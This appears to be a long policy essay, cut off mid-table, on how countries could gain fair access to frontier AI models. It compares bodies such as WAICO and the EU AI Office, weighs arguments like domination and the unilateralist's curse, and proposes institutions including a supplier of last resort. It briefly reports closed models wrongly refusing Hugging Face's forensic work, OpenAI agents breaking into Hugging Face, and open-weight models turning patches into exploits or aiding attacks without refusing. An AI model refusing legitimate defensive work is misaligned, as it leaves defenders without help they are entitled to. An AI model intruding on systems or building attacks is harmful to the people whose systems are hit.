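### Partnerships for protecting technology

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a small group of partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain. Financial Express describes it as an initiative for trusted supply chains in critical minerals, semiconductors, AI infrastructure and advanced systems. India joined in February 2026. The partners want to depend less on unfriendly suppliers and to keep sensitive technology from governments they distrust. The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 also coordinates how chosen partners protect technology.

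Such partnerships make sense partly because a thief will target the member that guards its chip designs least carefully. Common precautions could also widen access, because a holder state may share more with governments it expects to keep the technology secure. A country that wants to join could use published standards to identify the precautions it lacks. But the founders choose the members, so a careful applicant may still have to wait for an invitation.

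Joining an American partnership also doesn't guarantee access. The directive applied to nationals of Japan, South Korea and Britain even though all three countries had joined Pax Silica before June. In his speech, Xi demanded that countries oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, evidently criticizing American controls. But China also controls technology exports for security reasons, so a country that moved from an American partnership to a Chinese one would still have no right to supply.

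### The four tests

The table applies the four tests of a mandate to each body. The entries for WAICO assume that its agreement takes effect.

| Body | Covers the dangerous form? | One rule for all countries? | Can supply without case-by-case consent? | Money and staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Only as a subject of study | No access to give | No | Enough for reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | Only as a subject of discussion | All may attend, none is owed access | No | Enough for meetings |
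| WAICO | Not specifically | All may apply, none is owed access | No | Members' dues, amount not yet known |
| Network of institutes | Yes, for testing | No, members only | No | Each institute's own |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for testing | Within the EU only | For testing models on the EU market | Its own staff and EU funds |
| Pax Silica | Partly, mainly the supply chain | No, chosen partners only | No | Each government's own |

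Of the existing bodies, WAICO has the stated purposes closest to those of a body that would ensure equal access, and the EU's AI Office has the closest powers. The AI Office could pass the third test for officials who want to examine a model, because a developer that sells in Europe has to accept the AI Act's conditions in advance. No existing body passes the third test for a country that wants to use a model.

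### Whether a patchwork could do the job

Perhaps no single body needs to pass all four tests. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argue that a single institution for AI is unlikely and expect a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. AI affects too many fields, and governments disagree about too much, for one organisation to handle. A patchwork also lets some work continue when other work stalls. For instance, European officials can evaluate models without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty.

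The history of HIV medicines shows that separate efforts can greatly widen access even when no organisation has a mandate to make it equal. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, and hardly anyone in Africa received it. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, and trade ministers confirmed that countries could override patents to protect public health. A new international fund and an American aid programme then paid for much of the treatment, while the WHO simplified its guidelines so that nurses could provide it. About 30 million people now take these medicines.

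HIV medicines are not dangerous, so no government had a security reason to stop Cipla from selling them, and Cipla could make them without the original manufacturers' help. Once there was an independent supplier, other organisations could add money, legal protection and advice. International AI bodies offer advice, training and some testing, but there is no independent supplier of the strongest models.

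The bodies can't simply combine their strengths. WAICO is open to every country and the AI Office can fine a developer, but WAICO can't use the AI Office's fines to get a model for Kenya. A Kenyan official could read the UN panel's report, attend the Dialogue, send ten colleagues to a course in Shanghai and compare test results with Singapore, but a Kenyan hospital would still need permission to use the model from Washington or Beijing, or from a company that either government could overrule.

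Rivalry between the sponsors of these bodies may do more to help countries get access than the bodies' mandates do. India belongs to Pax Silica and will also have access to a Chinese-backed centre through BRICS, a group of large developing economies. A government that both sides want to win over can ask each for better terms, as several did with reactors during the Cold War. This favours India over Lesotho, which signed the WAICO agreement but has much less to offer either side.

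A patchwork could work for frontier models if it included a supplier that no holder state could stop. Open-weight models come closest to this because nobody can recall a copy that a hospital has already downloaded. If they kept up with closed models, they would give Kenya much of what it needs for defence, but Kimi K3 was still well behind closed models in the British and American tests.

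## Arguments for and against equal access between countries

A Kenyan hospital that needs permission from Washington or Beijing to use a technology is worse off than a hospital in Ohio, but that alone doesn't mean anyone should close the gap. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) identify three motives for spreading AI's benefits between countries in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Some people want poorer countries to grow faster, others want those countries to control more of the technology they use, and the states that hold the technology may mainly want allies and customers. A programme can serve one motive and work against another. For example, free accounts on an American model might help Ghana's economy and please Washington but leave Ghana more dependent on an American company.

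### Defence against a shared danger

The most straightforward argument for wider access concerns protection:

1. People who misuse a dangerous technology can harm any country.
2. Some countries can't protect themselves without that technology or something made with it.
3. Holder states could provide the protection at little cost or risk to themselves.
4. A state that can prevent serious harm at little cost should do so.

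Cyberattacks and pandemics both fit the first premise. The second is harder to establish. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They were arguing against a ban on open-weight models, and many of them profit when more people use AI. But a recent attack gives their claim some support. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's investigators tried to use leading closed models to work out what had happened. The models' safeguards wrongly classified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the investigators turned to open-weight models. An ordinary customer account for a closed model may therefore not be enough for a defender.

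Software fixes protect many countries that can't use Mythos, but attackers can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment with GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Hospitals that install updates slowly may be in more danger after a fix appears than before. They could benefit more from technicians who install updates quickly than from a licence for Mythos.

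The third premise has a precedent. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions also protects American satellites from debris. Similarly, an attacker who takes over computers in Nairobi can use them against a bank in New York, so a holder state gets some of the benefit when it helps secure them.

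The argument supports giving every country enough protection, with more help for those in greater need. It doesn't justify equal shares or require that every country be able to make the technology.

### Dependence as domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one party can interfere in another's choices at will, without having to answer to them for it. If a country's hospitals and power companies come to rely on a foreign model, and the holder state can withdraw it without giving reasons or hearing an appeal, then by this standard the holder state dominates the country even if it never withdraws the model.

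The June order showed that the United States has this power. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a holder state could exploit it. It could let a country grow dependent on its models and then threaten to withdraw them unless the country changed some policy. It could also restrict trade that would otherwise have gone ahead, then ask for concessions in return for easing the restriction. The analyst Anton Leicht thinks American governments will eventually use access to AI in this way. In *Cut Off*, he points out that the Trump administration already links unrelated disputes, for example by threatening to withhold intelligence to break a deadlock in trade talks.

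One reply is that all trade creates dependence, and Egypt's reliance on imported wheat is not usually considered domination. But Egypt can buy wheat from many countries, so no single seller can impose its terms. By contrast, only two countries have the strongest AI models, and either can refuse to sell access to them.

The domination argument can also count against generosity. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits may be more vulnerable after losing them than before it got them. A large gift that the giver can revoke at will increases this vulnerability. The argument therefore supports applying the same published criteria to every applicant, explaining decisions and allowing appeals, and giving each country a say in writing the criteria. It has little bearing on how many audits or doses each country should get.

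### What excluded countries might do

States that have a dangerous technology may also have selfish reasons to share it. A government that fears falling permanently behind might race to catch up, steal the technology or retaliate. If sharing made these responses less attractive, the states that shared would be safer.

There is evidence of both theft and retaliation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an American case against a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160m worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips in eight months. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies, China announced broad controls on rare earth minerals. Both governments then suspended their measures. These events don't prove that sharing would have prevented the dispute, because a government that wants a military lead might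 accept shared access and keep stealing.

Sharing technology instead of finished products could even start a race. Suppose a lagging country values winning at 100 and the resources it would use in racing at 15. With a 10% chance of winning, it would expect to lose 5, so it stays out. If a holder state then shares technology that raises this chance to 30%, the country expects to gain 15 and joins the race. In either case, the country would do better to stay out in exchange for finished products worth 20. Dennis and colleagues cite formal models in which narrowing the technological gap similarly encourages a lagging state to compete.

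The offer has to be credible, which is difficult after the events of June. It also favours countries that can cause trouble. China can restrict minerals, and a rich Gulf state might build its own data centres, but Lesotho can do neither. This argument gives holder states a reason to make deals with dangerous rivals, so it doesn't support any of the five readings of equality.

### A return for restraint

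Countries that agree to limits can have a claim on the countries that benefit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Applied to dangerous technologies, the argument is that some countries accept limits on what they make, buy or sell, that this makes the states that have the technologies safer, and that those who benefit from other people's restraint owe a fair return.

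Dennis and colleagues discuss a "grand bargain" in which countries that follow AI safety rules would receive benefits from AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar exchange. American controls on AI chips already depend on other countries' restraint, because the supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. When the Dutch government stops a company from selling chipmaking machines to China, the company loses sales and the United States gets some of the security it wanted.

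What a country is owed should depend on what it gives up. Lesotho gives up almost nothing by promising not to build a frontier model, because it couldn't have built one. But if holder states persuaded every government to ban downloads of powerful open-weight models, countries with no other way to get a powerful model would lose the most. They would have a strong claim to something in return, such as the use of a closed model.

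Hart's principle may also require something other than a payment. Countries that accept inspections of their data centres can ask holder states to accept inspections too. The argument supports giving countries an equal say in the restrictions and a greater return to those that sacrifice more. It gives no claim to a country outside the agreement, although that country's hospitals may still have a claim to protection.

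### More holders, more chances of disaster

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties with sharing AI's benefits. Sharing may be unnecessary because markets will spread the benefits anyway, or unworkable because nobody will pay for it. It may also be dangerous, conflict with the strategic aims of the states that have the technology, or become a tool of coercion. The danger is the most serious of these, since a large enough disaster could outweigh everything countries gain from access.

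Suppose each country that holds a technology has an independent 1% chance each year of causing a disaster, by accident or misuse. The chance that *n* such countries all get through a year safely is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Who has access | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 5 holders at 1% each | 4.9% |
| 50 holders at 1% each | 39.5% |
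| 190 holders at 1% each | 85.2% |
| 5 holders at 1%, plus 185 hosted users at 0.1% each | 21.0% |
| 5 holders at 1%, plus 185 hosted users at 0.01% each | 6.6% |

The first three rows are a strong argument against giving every country its own copy. They also imply that limiting the technology to five countries only makes the risk accumulate more slowly, because five holders over ten years carry the same 39.5% risk as fifty holders over one year.

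The 1% is an assumption, and history suggests that it can be too high. Since the bombing of Nagasaki, countries have held nuclear weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, and none has used one in war. If each had run a 1% risk every year, the chance of no country using one would have been less than 1%. Either the true risk was lower or the world has been very lucky. The record for AI is much shorter and less reassuring. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the worst incidents so far have come from the organizations that care most about safety, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which he attributes to few others having such dangerous models yet.

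The chances may not be independent either. If 190 countries ran the same model and it had a hidden fault, it might fail in many of them at once. The chance of at least one disaster in a given year would then be lower than the table shows, but the disaster could be much larger. A count of holders also leaves out defensive uses, which reduce the harm. For example, a country that has used the model to repair its power grid is harder to attack.

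#### Hosted access

In the last two rows of the table, the five holders instead host the model and the other 185 countries use it through an API, which lets the host cut off anyone who misuses it. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers can't cut off users of open-weight models this way, and that users can also remove the models' safeguards.

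If hosting makes each user ten times safer than a holder, the yearly risk falls from 85.2% to 21.0%, and the same 190 countries can still use the model. The 185 hosted users add about 16 percentage points to the risk from the five holders, or less than two if hosting makes them a hundred times safer. The case for hosted access therefore depends heavily on how much misuse a host can catch, and companies can't be sure how much they have missed.

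Withdrawing access works better for AI than for some other technologies. The host of an AI model can close an account within seconds, but a laboratory that has received a virus can grow more of it.

Revocable access also brings back the problem of domination. A host that can cut off a ministry for helping criminals can also cut it off over a trade dispute. Access can be both safe and reliable for the user only if the host may revoke it for misuse but for no other reason, and someone else can check why it was revoked. With that protection, the risk of disaster does not rule out sharing products according to need and applying the same criteria to every user, but it remains a strong objection to giving every country the ability to make the technology.

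### When one mistaken judgement is enough

Even a careful government with good intentions can do harm by misjudging a risk. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery could help people prepare defences, but it could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and it is soon widely known.

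The unilateralist's curse arises because each government's estimate of the benefits contains some error, and the most optimistic government acts. Suppose that releasing a powerful biological design tool would do more harm than good, and that each government has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. If only one government can release the tool, the chance of a harmful release is 5%. If five governments can each release it alone, the chance is 22.6%, and with fifty it is 92.3%. Stricter security would not help, because nobody in this example is careless or malicious.

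Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position conform to the group's judgement to some degree, for instance by following a majority vote. If the five governments decide by majority, at least three of them have to make the same mistake, and the chance of a harmful release falls to about 0.1%. In practice the chance would be higher, because officials in different countries read the same studies, which could mislead them all.

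A veto creates the reverse problem. If every government must agree before anyone shares the genetic sequence of a new virus, the most pessimistic government can block a useful release. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to prefer a joint decision both to letting each country decide alone and to requiring consensus. It supports giving countries an equal say over releases that nobody can undo, but not equal power to make them alone.

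### Governments that repress their citizens

A rule that treats all governments alike would give dangerous technology to some that would use it against their own people. A model that finds flaws in hospital computers can also find them in a journalist's phone, and Dennis and colleagues mention intrusive surveillance as a risk of wider access. A minister could also divert an allocation meant for 500 hospitals to the secret police. Dennis and colleagues ask which institutions could be trusted to distribute benefits fairly within a country with a weak government.

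Letting the states that have a dangerous technology decide who else gets it doesn't solve the problem of governments using it for repression. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments for use against terrorists and serious criminals, and Israel's defence ministry had to license the exports. Researchers later found the spyware on the phones of journalists in Mexico and opposition politicians in Poland. A state that controls access may overlook repression by a government whose support it wants.

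It would be better to judge uses and users instead of governments. A hospital could apply directly to use the model, and the host could check that the hospital scanned only its own network. Fixes to widely used software reach patients and journalists without going through a ministry. A repressive government might still stop its hospitals from applying, and its citizens would then lose help through no fault of their own, though giving the model to that government wouldn't necessarily have helped them either.

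This objection supports applying the same criteria to all applicants, provided that the criteria cover how people use the technology and apply to friendly governments too. It counts against defining equal access by comparing only governments, since two governments can have equal access while one country's citizens get nothing.

### Scarcity and cost

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI is becoming scarce for three reasons. Developers and governments worry about misuse and about rivals copying the models, there is too little computing power, and the US government, once it oversees access, may use that position for its own purposes. Computing power limits access because every answer from a frontier model occupies expensive chips, whereas Microsoft can sell one more copy of a word processor at almost no cost. When those chips are fully used, a new customer in Kenya displaces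 an existing one, perhaps in Texas, and American politicians may object.

The price can also exclude people. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of one leading model through its API cost about $18 a month in early 2025. That was about 9% of monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Someone else could pay, but countries have a poor record of keeping international promises. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. States that hold a technology will probably also be least willing to share it when it matters most to their own security.

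A minimum level of defence may still be affordable. AISI tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger protections than its earlier ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If finding weaknesses in a hospital's network took about as much computing, checking 1,000 hospitals would cost $168,000. Real networks are often larger and messier, and paying people to repair them would cost far more. Still, at that price, a shortage of chips seems a poor excuse for leaving hospitals unchecked. Scarcity is a much better objection to giving every country as much AI as its whole economy could use, so it favours ensuring that each country has enough for a minimum defence over giving them all equal shares.

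### Whether the problem will solve itself

If dangerous technology spreads quickly through markets and free downloads, countries don't need an institution to share it. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously because prices have fallen and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models. Several organisations have estimated how far these models trail the best closed ones.

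Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in its index of general ability between January and May 2026, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In AISI's tests of cyberattack skills, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as a closed model from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one that was nearly seven months older.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
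|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These estimates use different tests, so they don't show a clear trend. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Other evidence suggests a smaller gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek Matches OpenAI's Closed Model on Some Network Hacking Tasks* describes an evaluation by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 81% for a model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners. The DeepSeek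 attacks were also far cheaper, at $2 to $3 each.

Leicht replies that a defender needs the best AI, not merely a good one. Mythos's abilities may be cheap next year as prices fall, but attackers may have its successor by then. The Zero Energy test shows how much one generation of models can matter. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older, failed every time. The network had no security team, and a configuration error gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI had intended, but the older model failed under the same conditions.

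Whether Leicht is right depends on who is attacking. A hospital attacked by a foreign intelligence service using a frontier model may need that model or an equivalent to defend itself. Most criminals can't easily use the best closed models for attacks, because developers monitor how those models are used, so they are more likely to rely on open-weight ones. One such model, Kimi K3, helped British and American testers develop attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Against such criminals, a slightly older closed model might be good enough, if the hospital could get it and use it in time.

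Using AI models in time to defend against attacks is difficult. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open releases who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, whereas a hospital can't. In October a wave of serious software flaws came to light. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise and reported that emergency security teams were under strain. A country with few such teams would struggle even if it had the same models as everyone else.

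The supply of open-weight models could also end. Users can train the safeguards out of these models, so Leicht expects American officials to discourage them through procurement rules and pressure on the companies that host them. Existing copies would then fall further behind the newest models each year. Even if releases continue, each new closed model opens another gap, so a country that is always six months late has a permanent disadvantage.

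Markets therefore weaken the case for subsidising general use of older models, which many countries can already get cheaply. They do less to protect countries against attacks that use newer models. AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because defenders with the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become freely available. Hospitals without access to those closed models don't get this time, since they and their attackers can download a new open-weight model on the same day. Operators of closed models could still protect such hospitals by using the lag to check systems abroad as well as at home.

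## Institutions that could fill the gap

Anthropic or OpenAI could use the time before open-weight models catch up to check hospital software for security flaws in Kenya as well as in Ohio, but no existing body can require either company to do so. New institutions could keep a reserve for countries that lose access, require national licensing offices to apply the same rule, run a model for many countries, or distribute fixes without sharing the model. Each option needs the agreement of a state that holds the technology, and that state could later withdraw it.

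### A supplier of last resort

A supplier of last resort could provide frontier models to countries that lost their normal access. It would work much like software escrow, in which a developer deposits a program's source code with a neutral firm, which gives it to the customer if, for example, the developer goes bankrupt. Developers would deposit an encrypted copy of each frontier model with the supplier, which would reserve computing capacity to run it outside the countries that hold the technology. Countries that were cut off could then use the model through an API without being able to copy it.

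The IAEA's uranium bank has a similar purpose, but uranium keeps for decades, while an AI model may be obsolete within a year. A body that supplied AI models would therefore need each new one soon after its release.

A board of member states would adopt the criteria in advance, and a director would apply them. Suppose that the United States cuts off a country because of a quarrel over taxes on American software companies. A request would go as follows:

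1. The country's government reports that a service its hospitals were using has stopped and that it cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.
2. The United States has 72 hours to show that the country's users misused the model, or that it has withdrawn the model from everyone for safety reasons.
3. If it shows neither, the director opens accounts for hospitals, utilities and emergency services that the supplier has already vetted.
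4. These users pay the normal price. The supplier watches for misuse and can close individual accounts.
5. The emergency accounts close when normal supply resumes.

The country doesn't have to prove that the cut-off was political, which would be nearly impossible because governments rarely admit political motives. A holder state that cited national security without giving details, as in the June letter, would lose by default.

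The supplier should not keep running a model that its government has recalled for everyone as unsafe, so the director has to be able to recognise such a recall. June would have been a confusing case because Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The director should therefore go by the government's order, not the company's response. An exemption for selected domestic users, like the one on 26 June, would also show that the recall was not general.

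An emergency reserve could be fairly cheap to use. If checking one system costs $168 in computing, as in AISI's test on a simulated network, checking 500 systems a month in each of 20 countries for six months would cost about $10m. The supplier would also have to pay to keep the capacity available. It could reduce this cost by selling the capacity to ordinary customers who agreed to give it up at short notice, as cloud companies already do with spare computers. A reserve that could replace all the AI used in 20 economies would cost vastly more.

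A holder state might agree to a reserve because it wants to keep its foreign customers. After the June order, Britain's AI minister said British customers had been affected, raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to the government's £1.1bn investment in AI chips, according to AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The think tank CNAS (2025) had advised the US government to support foreign access to useful AI applications, partly so that fewer countries would want their own frontier computing. A reserve could help with this, but it would also weaken the threat to cut off access, which some American officials may want to keep.

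#### How a holder state could override the promise

The United States could promise by treaty not to interfere with the reserve, but in American courts a later statute overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents have withdrawn from several treaties without asking Congress. American officials could also order developers to stop depositing new models. A treaty could let the supplier keep the models it already had, but the company running its computers might still obey the US government, especially if that company was American or needed American chips.

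*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could make such a promise harder to break. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. The developer would encrypt the model so that only particular devices could run it. Users could ask the model questions in private but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. Petrie and colleagues say this could give another state irrevocable access to a model while assuring the developer that it would not spread.

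The same design could also let a holder state cut a country off. Petrie and colleagues suggest that, to stay secure, the devices might have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop working. Whoever approves the updates could then disable the reserve by refusing one. But the design also lets a group of states share control of the rules. If any five of seven members could approve an update, the United States and one ally could not block it, although three members could. The same majority could stop a model that turned out to be dangerous.

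Nobody has yet built the full system. In 2025 the encryption available for AI chips did not cover work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Early versions of the system might also be less secure than the design requires. Even perfect hardware could only protect access to models that the developer had already delivered, so a holder state could let the reserve become outdated by withholding newer models.

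### A common licence and certified countries

A reserve helps a country that has lost access, but many countries never had access to the strongest models. These countries might benefit more from a reform requiring each holder state's licensing office to judge foreign and domestic applicants by the same standard.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that could fill part of the gap. It would certify countries instead of firms. In one version, a country would have to license frontier models, the firms that train them and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Evaluators would check whether the country had passed these rules and was enforcing them. The country's own regulators would oversee its companies, so developers would not have to expose their most valuable secrets to foreign inspectors.

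Certificates would matter because certified countries could refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips and models to them. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often leave it to each other to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishment is costly. Under this proposal, every member's law would already include the penalty, so avoiding imposing it would take political effort.

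Trager and colleagues designed the system mainly to control the risks of AI. They expect that a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for a country to import AI technology. Kenya could therefore meet every standard and still be refused a model. A version meant to equalise access would forbid licensing offices to refuse users from certified countries on grounds of nationality, and it would include an appeal. A Kenyan hospital would then get access as follows:

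1. Kenya passes the required laws and asks for an evaluation.
2. The organisation certifies Kenya or lists what it has to fix.
3. The hospital applies to the American licensing office, which checks its purpose and the security of its network, as it would for a hospital in Ohio.
4. If the office refuses, it gives reasons, so that the hospital can fix the problem and apply again.
5. If the reasons don't fit the common standard, Kenya appeals to a panel with no members from either country. Kenya can also appeal if the organisation denies it a certificate.

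The standard could still exclude countries that can't afford a regulator. Trager and colleagues would let such a country ask the organisation to monitor its firms directly, which would cost less than building an agency. The country would still control the penalties.

They also want the board to include states with and without frontier AI, along with technical experts and civil society. One option is to reserve seats for the most advanced AI states, as the IAEA's board does for nuclear technology. This would make the United States and China more willing to join but give other countries less than an equal say. The advanced states would gain protection against unsafe development abroad, and their companies would gain a large market with one set of rules.

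Appeal rulings would be hardest to enforce against the countries with the best AI models. Suppose the panel finds that the United States unfairly refused Kenya access, and the United States ignores the ruling. The organisation's strongest penalty would be to withdraw the American certificate, which would require other members to stop importing American AI products. Few would give up the best models to defend Kenya's right to use them.

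The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and is one of the models for the proposal, has never had to make such a choice. In 2016 its evaluators found that the United States did not comply with the rule on identifying the real owners of companies, but the country's other results were good enough to keep it off FATF's public list of places with weak controls. Leaving it off the list may have been correct under the criteria, but it also spared the other members from having to treat American banks as suspect.

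A milder remedy would be more credible. The panel could require existing accounts to stay open during an appeal unless the holder state showed evidence of immediate danger. A company could comply with this more easily than with an order to grant a new licence, because it would only have to leave existing accounts open.

### A jointly owned operator

Countries would depend less on a foreign licensing office if they owned the operator. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes one version of this, the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would buy, commission or develop advanced AI and supply it to countries the market serves badly. It would be modeled partly on the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

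An international institution would find it extremely expensive to develop its own frontier AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that training one in 2030 could require 5 gigawatts of power, after total investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Kenya's power stations can together produce a little over 3 gigawatts. A partnership that included several rich countries might manage it, but such an institution would more likely pay an existing developer for a model and run it for its members.

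Each year, Kenya's health ministry would submit a list of the hospitals that needed the model, with what each would use it for. The operator's staff would check the list against published criteria and divide the available capacity according to need. Each approved hospital would then get its own account, so the ministry could not pass its whole allocation to the police. A hospital with no trained staff could ask for an engineer. Ho and colleagues think this kind of help is essential, because a country without skills, infrastructure and local companies would gain little from access alone.

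The owners would also have to agree on how to divide votes. If votes followed contributions, the United States or a few rich countries could decide everything, but if each country had one vote, the contributors might not pay. One possible model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Its American member began with about 61% of the votes. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, investment shares depended largely on how much each member used the satellites, and every government had one vote in a separate assembly. Intelsat's founding purpose included serving all areas of the world without discrimination, and it connected many countries that could not have launched a satellite themselves.

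The United States accepted the arrangement partly because Intelsat bought American satellites and spread American standards during the Cold War. The United States also kept control of the rockets. When France and West Germany wanted to launch their own Symphonie satellites, it agreed only if the satellites were used for experiments and did not compete with Intelsat. This gave Europe a stronger reason to develop its Ariane rocket. An AI operator that rented an American model or bought American chips would be similarly dependent, because its members could own all of its buildings and still need American permission for the next delivery.

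Ho and colleagues warn that AI systems strong enough to protect countries from dangerous AI are likely to be dangerous themselves if stolen. The operator of such systems might have to exclude governments likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only countries that accept common safety rules. The second condition is easier to apply fairly because a country can work towards meeting it.

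Belfield suggests a narrower partnership in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at sites with strict security. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than training by large companies or separate national projects. It might also be easier to agree on than a global operator, since the United States already shares secrets with these allies. But a Kenyan hospital would still have to deal with a group of foreign owners, and might have fewer independent suppliers to turn to.

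### A shared repair service

An institution could protect countries without giving any of them a frontier model. Its engineers would use the model to find flaws in members' critical systems and help fix them. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, already does some of this with simpler tools. It scans the public internet every day and sends free reports on exposed systems to response teams in most countries. A service using a model like Mythos could find flaws that these scans miss.

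A hospital in Mombasa would use the service like this:

1. Kenya nominates its critical systems, and the owner of each one consents to a check.
2. The engineers scan the hospital's network, with limits on what the model may touch so that it doesn't disrupt patient care.
3. They send the results only to the hospital and to Kenya's national response team.
4. They test a fix on a copy of the system and help the hospital install it.
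5. If the flaw is in widely used software, they tell its developer, and every member gets the fix at the same time.
6. They scan again to confirm that the fix worked.

An independent board would decide which systems to work on first using two published measures: how many people a failure could hurt and how exposed the system is. The board could then allocate help by need, regardless of whether a government was friendly. Like assistance after a chemical attack, the service would protect countries without giving them the weapon, but it would begin before an attack.

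It would require less of the holder state than a common licence or a jointly owned model. American or British engineers could do the most sensitive work at sites their governments trust, and no other country would receive the model. The holder state would benefit too, since criminals could no longer use the repaired computers to attack its banks.

The main danger is the service's records, because a list of unrepaired flaws in foreign hospitals and power grids would be valuable to a spy. Leicht points out that an agency like the NSA would like to know which flaws a new model can find, because it may be using some of them. The agency could ask the service to delay a report. The hosting company may also hold sensitive data. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and a foreign ministry might reasonably hesitate to leave information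 about its weak points there.

The service could reduce this risk by deleting results once a fix is in place and letting inspectors from several countries audit any delay. If the sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose worked, the scan could run in Nairobi without the developer seeing the results or Kenya copying the model. Until such chips work, a country could submit its hospitals for scanning but leave out its defence ministry.

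A holder state could stop new scans by cutting off the service's funding or its access to the model. The world already relies on American money for some shared protection. The CVE Program, for example, assigns the standard numbers that security teams everywhere use to identify publicly known software flaws, and in April 2025 the US government extended its funding only about a day before it would have lapsed. But no government can take back a fix that a hospital has already installed, so a member that was cut off would lose only future help.

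### Access in return for restraint

A holder state may accept some of these institutions out of self-interest, but the stronger ones reduce its control. The usual proposal to compensate the state for this loss is a bargain in which other countries get access and in return agree to limits on dangerous AI.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) describes an institution whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely and cooperating to stop non-members from undermining those efforts. He thinks the countries that receive benefits should have a leading role in choosing them. They might choose cheap access to models, reserved computing capacity, help adapting a model to local needs, training or cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

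Belfield's proposal gives chips the same role. He combines four institutions:

| Institution | Its task | How chips encourage participation |
|---|---|---|
| National regulation | Check risks before and after training a frontier model | Companies that refuse cannot gather enough chips |
| International AI Agency | Monitor national rules and promote access | Countries need its approval |
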